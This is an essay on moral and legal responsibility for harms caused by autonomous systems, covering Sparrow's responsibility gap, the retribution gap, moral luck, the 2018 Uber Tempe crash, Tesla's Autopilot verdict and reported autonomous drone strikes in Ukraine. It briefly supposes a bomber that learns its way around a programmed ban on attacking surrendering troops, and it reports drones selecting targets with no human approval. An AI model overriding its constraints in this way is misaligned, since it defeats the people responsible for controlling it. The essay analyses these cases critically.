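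To blame the machine, we would have to be able to punish it. An army could lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to pity. If a victim's relative asked whether the machine had suffered enough, pointing to a mechanical fault, such as gears that needed oil, would not be an adequate answer. And if we later learned that a different aircraft had dropped the bombs, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished. A machine that met these conditions would be a person, so the army would lose its reason for building it, which was to fight without risking its own soldiers.

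Sparrow argues that a machine could be independent enough to clear its commander of blame but not independent enough to take the blame itself, and that child soldiers are already in this position. They make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not control them, but they are too young to understand the morality of what they do. Unreliability is not the problem, because a child assassin may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter this middle zone and stay there. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal, contends that his argument presupposes something incoherent. The example of child soldiers is a fairly good defence against that charge, because it shows that agents in the middle zone exist.

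The comparison with a child soldier is a weaker defence of the commander, since the Cambridge handbook chapter uses the same example to blame the officer who arms the child. Sparrow partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does, for instance by creating the circumstances in which it acts. So the comparison suggests that the officer is not to blame in quite the same way as if he had fired the gun, but it does not clear him.

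Another footnote is a bigger problem for Sparrow's example. It explains that the aircraft's "reasons" need not resemble human thoughts. They could be the output of a calculation based on goals its programmers gave it, such as preserving friendly forces, damaging enemy morale and gathering data on new munitions. But people chose those goals, and programmers who tell a bomber to value the enemy's fear without ruling out attacks on surrendering troops are careless in an ordinary way, like whoever writes the bad scoring rules for Wiener's war machine. There is a real responsibility gap only if the programmers forbade such attacks and tested the prohibition thoroughly, and the machine still learned a way around it. This could happen, but it is a narrower case than the one Sparrow describes.

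### Must every killing have someone to answer for it?

Even if nobody deserves blame for the massacre, Sparrow needs a further premise to conclude that armies should not use the aircraft. The premise is that an army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He applies this to all the enemies it kills, though it matters most for wrongful deaths. One argument for the premise, based on respect, is that we treat people like vermin if we kill them and nobody takes responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. A more practical argument is that the rule against attacking civilians has to bind somebody, and courts cannot prosecute a war crime that has no culprit.

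But ordinary weapons fail too. Horowitz (2016) points out in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare* that no one was personally accountable when a malfunctioning American Patriot missile battery shot down allied aircraft in 2003. He asks whether autonomous weapons should have to meet a higher standard. If justice required someone to blame for every wrongful death, hardly any army with complicated weapons could fight justly, even to repel an invasion.

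Sparrow anticipated this. He writes that accidents happen, especially in war, but he counts them as regrettable failures to live up to the principle. He objects to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to find anyone responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines have the same fault. He could add that somebody might have been held responsible for the Patriot's mistake, although nobody was. An inquiry can find that a designer or officer was careless, and the authorities can still let the matter drop.

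The argument then depends heavily on the word "typically". Suppose an army sends out its robot bomber 10,000 times and it commits one massacre that nobody could have foreseen. Human pilots on the same missions would have committed five, each with a culprit. Whether responsibility is typically missing depends on the other 9,999 missions. If the commander is responsible when the machine destroys the enemy tanks it was meant to, responsibility is missing once in 10,000 missions, and the bomber resembles the Patriot more than the mine. If he is not responsible for any target the machine picks for itself, responsibility is missing every time. So the premise rules out the weapon only if Sparrow's disputed argument about the commander succeeds. Even then, it implies that the army should prefer five massacres with culprits to one without, which would be hard to justify to the people trying to surrender.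 Sparrow could reply that trials deter later massacres. That may be true of pilots, but it is an argument about the number of deaths, which could favour either side.

Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, doubts that permission to kill depends on someone being responsible for the killing. One tradition in the ethics of killing, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions. Another focuses on whether the target has made himself liable to attack, for instance by being responsible for an unjust threat. On the second view, a machine might permissibly destroy a tank crew even if nobody could be held responsible for what it did. Killing the surrendering men would be wrong whether or not anyone was to blame, because they are no longer a threat. This leaves Sparrow with his point about the relatives, who may want an answer even when the killing was lawful.

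Sparrow later put more weight on respect, arguing that autonomous weapons convey no respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. The reply *Robots and Respect* (2016) holds that they do not really differ from accepted weapons in this way. This seems right for many accepted weapons, since it is hard to see what respect a bomb dropped from 10,000 metres conveys. Sparrow does not object to every machine that picks a target. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he says he finds it hard to worry much about a modern anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

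### The retribution gap

The relatives may want someone punished as well as an answer. The legal philosopher John Danaher starts from that wish in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), which is about everyday robots rather than weapons. When a robot injures someone, the law can provide compensation through strict liability or an insurance fund. It cannot provide a culprit in the same way, because retribution means punishing people in proportion to what they deserve. Danaher thinks that deserving punishment takes intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just an ordinary lapse. As robots do more of the harm, people will keep looking for someone to punish and will often find nobody who deserves it. He calls this mismatch the *retribution gap*.

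He has much evidence that the wish is strong. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules even at a loss to themselves, and brain studies suggest that they enjoy it. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people who claim to favour deterrence often punish according to blameworthiness instead. After the 2008 financial crisis, fining the banks did not satisfy the public, which wanted individual bankers to suffer.

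People might satisfy the wish by blaming the robot, much as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the BBC comedy *Fawlty Towers*. One experiment found that people blamed a delivery robot more when it had more autonomy, and less when it explained what it was doing. Danaher does not find this reassuring, because a company could use such tendencies to design robots that attract the blame the company deserves.

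Even if the wish is sound and wrongdoers do deserve to suffer, it does not follow that someone must suffer whenever a robot kills. Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution should see no injustice in the gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The main lesson is then that courts should not stretch the idea of gross negligence to make a scapegoat of an engineer, however much the public wants one. The wish may also be for something stronger, that someone can be held to account for every wrongful killing. If that is sound, robots should perhaps not be sent to kill, because nobody could be held to account for the wrongful deaths they cause, and this is close to Sparrow's conclusion.

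In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), Steven Kraaijeveld argues that the wish for retribution is a mistake. He classes it as a deontological intuition, roughly a feeling that an act is required whatever its results, and tries to debunk it by showing that its source gives us no reason to trust it. Danaher's evidence supports his argument, because people with an inborn drive to punish that is pleasant to satisfy would probably feel it whether or not anyone deserved punishment. But pity for the victims presumably has a similar origin, so Kraaijeveld must explain why we should distrust one feeling and keep the other.

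If Kraaijeveld is right, the gap is no reason to punish anyone or ban anything, but people will still want to punish someone and may act on that desire. Danaher worries that they will lose trust in the courts and turn to vigilantism. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in revenge. Officials would have to persuade such people that nobody was to blame, and could hardly do so without a thorough investigation. Danaher also sees an opportunity for opponents of retribution, since the public may be more open to arguments about preventing harm when there is no culprit to hate.

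### The moral gambit

Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who work on the ethics of military technology, suggest that people could accept blame in advance, which they call a *moral gambit*. A designer, developer or officer learns as much as possible about an autonomous weapon and takes every available precaution. She then goes ahead, knowing she cannot predict everything it will do. She hopes nothing will go wrong and agrees to be morally responsible if it does.

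Her acceptance has to be voluntary, so it cannot simply come with a rank or a job. It also has to be personal, meaning that she accepts praise or blame as a judgement on her own character, not as a representative of the army. In return, the army must give her a fair chance to judge the risk, which includes buying systems that people can interpret and keeping a record of how each one was developed.

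Taddeo and Blanchard then restrict the gambit in a way that excludes Sparrow's bomber. They allow it only for weapons with a non-lethal purpose, such as disabling equipment, because an officer using a lethal weapon would be gambling with other people's lives. They argue that even enemy soldiers, who may have given up their right not to be attacked, did so on the assumption that anyone who killed them would do so intentionally. This is doubtful, because artillery has always killed soldiers whom nobody was aiming at, and few people object to it for that reason. The distinction between lethal and non-lethal weapons is also less firm than it looks, because it rests on the weapon's purpose. Taddeo and Blanchard admit that a non-lethal weapon may kill, so an officer who uses one is gambling with lives too, though presumably at better odds. If the odds are what matters, the gambit might be acceptable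 with a lethal weapon over empty sea but not with a non-lethal one in a crowded hospital.

A deeper problem is that accepting blame may not make anyone blameworthy. A man who guarantees his brother's loan owes the bank money if the brother defaults, because the guarantee created the debt. But if he promises to be guilty of whatever his brother does next year and the brother robs a shop, the promise does not make him a robber. Like the guarantee, an officer's consent can create a duty, in her case to explain, apologise or resign, which would give the victims somebody to face. It cannot give her the foresight she lacked. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves say that it would be unfair to ask people to take responsibility for every unpredictable outcome, and it is not clear how volunteering makes the blame more accurate.

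The gambit may work better as a way to screen weapons. If no officer who understands a weapon will take responsibility for it, the army has a good reason not to use it. This requires that officers can refuse without ruining their careers. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* proposes a related approach for decisions to go to war, in which an actor takes responsibility for what an AI system decides, with help from oversight bodies. A standing body could build expertise that a single officer lacks, though its members could also shift blame to each other.

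### Two commanders

Suppose two commanders launch the same type of weapon. They have read the same test reports and taken the same precautions, and both accept a 2% chance that it will attack the wrong target. One weapon destroys an enemy radar, and the other destroys a van with a family in it. Most people would blame the second commander more, and he would probably blame himself more, although both commanders knew the same things and made the same decision.

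This is a case of *moral luck*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) says this occurs when we correctly judge a person morally even though a significant part of what we judge her for depends on factors beyond her control. We seem to believe that people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we often judge them by how things turn out. For example, many courts punish murder more heavily than attempted murder, even if the only difference is that the attempted murderer's gun jammed. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel drew attention to this problem in the 1970s.

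*In Defense of Moral Luck*, by the philosopher Robert Hartman, defends the everyday judgement. He thinks luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is, so the second commander could be more to blame because he killed a family. His opponents think the commanders are equally to blame, or equally innocent, because they took the same gamble. They can explain why the second commander seems more to blame by pointing out that a bad result is often evidence of carelessness. If we knew only about the van, we would be right to suspect him. Here we know the two were equally careful, so the suspicion should disappear.

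As with the two companies that sell the same robot dog, a lot depends on whether the risk was reasonable. If 2% was too high for the sake of a radar, the second commander can complain that his colleague was blamed too little, but not that he himself is blamed too much, as long as his blame is no heavier than he deserves for taking the risk. If the risk was justified, an army that punished him would be punishing him for the route the van took, though he may still owe the surviving relatives an apology, like Kiener's lorry driver.

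The moral gambit has particular difficulty with this case because it treats blame as a judgement on character. Both commanders had the same character at launch, and both could have accepted the same responsibility. If the van makes us judge one of them more harshly, we are no longer judging only character. Otherwise, each deserves only whatever blame comes from taking the gamble, regardless of the outcome.

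Blaming commanders for the risks they take, whatever the outcome, is also difficult in practice. At a 2% risk, 49 launches in 50 will end well on average, so an army that investigates only the bad ones will overlook nearly all its reckless commanders. It would also have to examine some of the launches in which nothing went wrong.

### Answering for the launch

If commanders deserve judgement for taking the risk, perhaps there was never a responsibility gap. Like Porter, Leveringhaus focuses on the decision to delegate, and he thinks that talk of a gap too easily excuses the people who deploy a weapon. They knowingly impose a risk on everyone in the area, and they are responsible for that choice whether it is reasonable or reckless.

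Benedikt Bussmann, an ethicist who moved from a university to the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall in October 2026, holds a similar view. In *KI im Krieg*, an interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*, he quotes a German military saying that responsibility is indivisible, and assigns it to those who deployed the weapon knowing that they could not fully control it. He also wants everyone involved to work out their own responsibilities instead of searching for a single culprit. This view is convenient for a manufacturer because it puts most of the burden on the customer, but Leveringhaus defends much the same view on independent grounds.

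Horowitz reports a related objection, that Sparrow's side treats weapons as agents when they are tools. On this view, whoever activates a tool must make sure it will behave properly, as far as anyone can predict. Horowitz finds this most convincing for munitions, because a person still decides to launch each one at something. It is harder to apply to an aircraft that picks its own targets, unless the people who launch it understand it and the mission well. He worries most about software that plans a whole campaign, since people might carry out its plans without understanding them or feeling responsible. He also concedes that it is arguably unfair to hold commanders accountable for malfunctions that were not their fault, though the prospect of being held accountable would give them a strong incentive to be careful.

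This view is right about what a commander has to explain, but it does not always identify someone to blame. If launching Sparrow's bomber was reasonable, the commander can justify the decision, and nobody is to blame for the men's deaths. The dead men's side might receive money. As Leveringhaus notes, the United States paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and shot Afghan civilians, although nobody had ordered him to. In that case, however, the families could also blame Bales for the killings.

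A commander's account also depends on what designers and testers have told him. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that responsibility spreads among designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes named accountability roles and hostile audits that use undisclosed tests. He examines what such measures would have changed in eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that none is enough alone. Named roles should make it easier to find out who failed to check something, but they will not help when everyone checked properly. Taddeo and Blanchard distrust responsibility that comes from holding a post, because it can produce scapegoats. This worry seems fair unless the person in the post has the power to stop the weapon's use.

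### Schwarz on answering to people

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, argues that procedures like these miss much of what responsibility involves. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs in September 2026, she observes that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without resolving it in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. Attention has gone instead to building "responsible AI" and making it comply with international humanitarian law. She considers this work important but too narrow, because an army can obey the law and still act unethically.

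She starts from the Latin origin of "responsibility", which suggests a pledge in return. On her account, to be responsible is to answer to other people, and to regard everyone affected by an attack as a human being rather than a data point. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, similarly distinguishes traceability from accountability. Logs might record who launched Sparrow's bomber, when, and with what data, but the relatives would still need someone to tell them why the men died.

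The meaning of an old Latin verb doesn't determine what responsibility requires today. But Schwarz's account, like Kiener's, allows that an officer could owe the relatives something without being guilty. It also applies to predictable weapons, since a machine that did exactly what its makers expected could still reduce its victims to data points. It is therefore of limited help in deciding which of many people should answer for a massacre that none of them foresaw.

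Schwarz wants people to ask whether what they are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future. She had already warned in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics had "taken a leave of absence" from warfare as AI became part of its foundations. An advantage of her question is that people can ask it before anyone has died. But to answer it they must forecast the effects of a whole technology, which sounds harder than predicting what one aircraft will do.

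Yet broad forecasts are sometimes easier to make than specific ones. While researching his paper, Sparrow wrote to the manager of the US Army's main robotics programme, who insisted that a human would approve any decision to use lethal force. Sparrow predicted that this would not last, because waiting for approval takes time and an enemy can attack the radio link. In June 2026, according to Homeland Security Newswire, a report emerged that ten Ukrainian drones had picked out and attacked targets on their own while cut off from their operators.

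## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: blame falls on the safety driver

On the evening of March 18, 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Anyone who tests a self-driving car in a city can predict that it will eventually encounter someone crossing the road in the wrong place. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver at the wheel, whose job was to take over in an emergency, is the only person a court has punished for the death.

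The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents but does not assign blame. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, on a route that Uber's cars had already covered some 50,000 times.

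### The last 5.6 seconds

The car's sensors worked. They picked up Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
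| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; a one-second pause before any braking begins |
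| 0.2 | Bicycle | The pause ends, an alarm sounds and the car starts a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it changed an object's label, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but each new label erased the record of her sideways movement. The software gave pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crossing, so to predict that she would cross, it had to keep her labeled as a pedestrian long enough to calculate her direction from her positions.

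By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, avoiding her required braking harder than Uber's limit of 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity. Uber had programmed the one-second pause for such emergencies because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm alerted the driver when it began. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash, not just to make it less severe.

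The car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, immediately braking as hard as Uber allowed would have cut the impact speed to below 20 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, and with that restriction the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, so removing the pause alone would have achieved little.

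The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to handle conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but Britain's Thatcham Research tested a real car against a moving dummy and found that the car either stopped in time or slowed a lot.

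Vasquez was looking down for most of those 5.6 seconds, from six seconds before the impact until about one second before it. She had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console before setting off, and her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. Over the whole drive, she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data ruled this out. Her lawyers later said that she had been looking at a work messaging app for Uber's employees while the show played, Fox News reported.

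### What Uber could have known

Nobody could have foreseen that Herzberg would cross there at 9:58 that night, or which labels the software would give her. Some evidence suggested that the risk was low. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries in ten years, and in 18 months of testing in autonomous mode, Uber's cars had hit only a bent bollard and a parked car.

Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads outside marked crossings. It trained its drivers for this on a closed course with motorised dummies, and drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. Uber also knew that software still in development would misclassify objects. Yet it built a system that handled both problems badly, and it switched off the Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. Each choice had an engineering reason, but together they left the driver to catch almost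 everything the software missed.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber weakened that safeguard too by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) notes that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Other drivers probably broke the rules without being caught.

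Uber had little reason to expect that Vasquez would stream a show, because she had a clean disciplinary record and had won a performance award. But it had good reason to expect that some of its drivers would look at their phones. It could foresee how often this would happen, but not the specific incident. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, came close to this distinction when he wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

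Uber's later changes suggest that it could have prevented the crash with more effort. By December 2018 it had changed its radar frequencies to avoid interference, so that the Volvo's own braking system could stay on. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer paused before braking. Uber also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's own simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation was a fairly easy test, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong. The radar change is better evidence that Uber could have prevented the crash, because it knew about the interference beforehand.

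### Who answered

Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote in a March 2019 letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She sent the question of charging Vasquez back to Maricopa and recommended an expert analysis of what a driver would or should have seen. The law firm Jones Day (2019) points out that she did not explain her decision about Uber.

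Criminal negligence usually requires a gross deviation from reasonable conduct, which would likely have been hard to prove because there were few rules to measure Uber's conduct against. Arizona did not make companies apply for permission to test, and no federal standard covered automated driving or required emergency braking. But a prosecutor could have pointed to companies that kept two people in the car. Polk also made her decision more than eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's inadequate safety culture.

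Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

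Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing programme soon after the crash, Fortune reported in March 2019. The company lost a test site with 40 cars and more than 250 drivers. But because it settled, no jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can absorb the blame despite having had limited control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

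One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers blamed human error, because operators had shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level, and the indirect reading misled the operators. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots stalled the plane. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on that plane.

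Elish thinks operators get blamed not only because companies look for scapegoats, but also because of how people design and certify these systems. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over, so if the handover still goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's. Uber's design had the same effect. The pause and the gentle slowdown worked as Uber intended, and its emergency plan relied on the driver to step in, so under that plan the failure was Vasquez's.

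The obvious objection is that Vasquez neglected a plain duty. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who had a misleading gauge, she only had to look through the windscreen. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. In a police test at the same spot and hour, an officer driving the car slowly could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet away. Uber's rules banned phone use, and True Story Award's *I'm the Operator* describes a poster in the company's garage that warned drivers about phones. The show was playing before the car reached the public road. This looks like what Holly Smith calls a benighting act, because Vasquez's earlier choice left her unaware of Herzberg.

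Elish can reply that the duty was plain but that people are bad at performing it. Research cited by the NTSB shows that people monitor automation poorly and are less likely to notice failures when they are rare. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The research explains why a driver's attention drifts, but it is a weaker excuse for putting on a television show before setting off. The website Visual Expert therefore goes too far when it accuses the NTSB of contradicting this research by naming Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The NTSB also listed several contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of drivers, Arizona's lax oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine.

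The objection shows that Vasquez deserved blame, but not that she deserved all of it. If Kiener is right that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it, her neglect does not reduce Uber's responsibility. The crumple zone is more convincing as a claim about who else escapes blame than as a claim that the operator is innocent. Elish was writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, but in Tempe her idea fits the criminal law better than it fits public opinion. The NTSB publicly described Uber's failings at length, but only Vasquez was convicted.

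### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide fault into percentages, while a criminal court can only convict a defendant or not. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

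McGee's lapse was much like Vasquez's, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, leaving 67% for McGee, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The verdict against Tesla came to about $243 million, made up of $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

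The victims' side argues that McGee, a Tesla customer, was misled about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Vasquez, by contrast, had at least three weeks of training, which covered the software's limits. But Uber had much more power over Vasquez than Tesla had over McGee, since it employed her, set her route and filmed her at work. A jury might well have given Uber a larger share of the fault than Tesla's 33%.

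Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla and want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the total to about $172 million. A manufacturers' association objects that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, according to Kang's *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026). Uber's chiming camera weakens this objection, because it suggests that carmakers can do quite a lot about inattentive drivers.

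In November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). If the judges accept that argument, all the legal fault will fall on the driver, as it did in Tempe.

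## The 2026 Zaporizhzhia drone strike: what did its operators intend?

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian attack drone approached a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Unlike the cars in Tempe and Key Largo, which had someone at the wheel, it had nobody on board, and probably nobody was steering it from the ground. The drone, a mass-produced model called the Molniya, failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

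Most of what outsiders know about the strike comes from a New York Times investigation published in August. Meduza's summary, *NYT* (2026), describes how Ukrainian investigators think the drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. When it gets close, the software searches the camera's images for objects it has learned to recognise and picks one to hit. In this case the drone was probably heading for propane tanks. The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writes instead that the operators programmed it to destroy the tanks. Either way, somebody trained the software to attack propane tanks and somebody sent the drone to a place that had some. These may have been different people, and the operators may not have known exactly what the software would target.

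The deaths resulted from a flying error. Nothing suggests that the software mistook a person for a tank, and a remote pilot could have hit the same wall. But a pilot with live video might have seen the building in time, or steered away from the people below once a crash was unavoidable.

### The evidence for autonomy

Ukrainian air defence commanders first suspected autonomy because the drones had cameras but no antenna for a link to an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna does not prove autonomy by itself, because a drone can also fly a pre-programmed route to a fixed point. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, but a drone can use one just to navigate by comparing the ground below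 with stored images, and these drones carried such images.

The best evidence is the unencrypted code on the drone's computer, which showed experts which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognise and attack. A drone flying to fixed coordinates has no use for that ability. Many drones in this war use similar software to lock onto a target that an operator has picked on a screen, but this drone had no antenna, so no operator could have picked one. The code and the missing antenna are fairly strong evidence that the software was meant to choose the target. They don't establish what the software did on July 6, and it may not have locked onto anything before the drone hit the wall.

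The evidence has other weaknesses. The investigators belong to one side in the war, and the wreckage they showed reporters came from two other drones that had failed to explode, not from the one used in the fatal strike. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted that no independent laboratory had yet identified the chip in a recovered Molniya. Nvidia has since confirmed from photographs that the part is its own, but this does not show what the software did with it.

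On the other hand, the claim fits what Russia was already doing. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) had described another Russian drone, the V2U, which picked its own targets and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. Bondar, an analyst at an American think tank, says that if the findings hold up, the Zaporizhzhia strike is the first documented case in which a Russian drone of this kind killed civilians. According to Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας*, she also says that such technology does not make every stage of an operation fully autonomous. People chose the petrol station, but the drone probably still counted as an autonomous weapon for the last part of its flight.

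### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine had tried something less restricted about two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they found there. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy, according to Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying of this mode, "Everything it sees will be killed." Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and the unit concluded from what they found that it had killed a couple of soldiers and destroyed a truck.

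There is no recording of the attack. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to Glavnoe.in.ua's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*. As a drone maker, he also has an interest in advertising what drones can do. He says Ukraine never used the mode more widely, because its defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack.

The evidence about Bakhmut is fairly good on what the operators intended but poor on what happened. In Zaporizhzhia, the dead and the wreckage are evidence of what happened, but the operators' orders are not public, so there is little evidence of what they intended.

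### Applying double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the traditional way to judge people who cause harm they did not want. On the usual version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if:

1. the act is not wrong in itself;
2. the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
4. the good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

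In the textbook example, one pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing that some people living next to it will die. Another bombs their homes to break the enemy's morale. Even if the same number of people die, the doctrine can permit the first raid but always forbids the second.

Attacking a petrol station is not wrong in itself if the station is a military target. Under international humanitarian law, a civilian object becomes one when it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A station that fuels army trucks might qualify, but neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions any sign that this one did. The law of war judges how an army fights separately from whether it should be fighting at all, so this question matters even to readers who think Russia's invasion is unjust and would see nothing good in destroying fuel to help it succeed.

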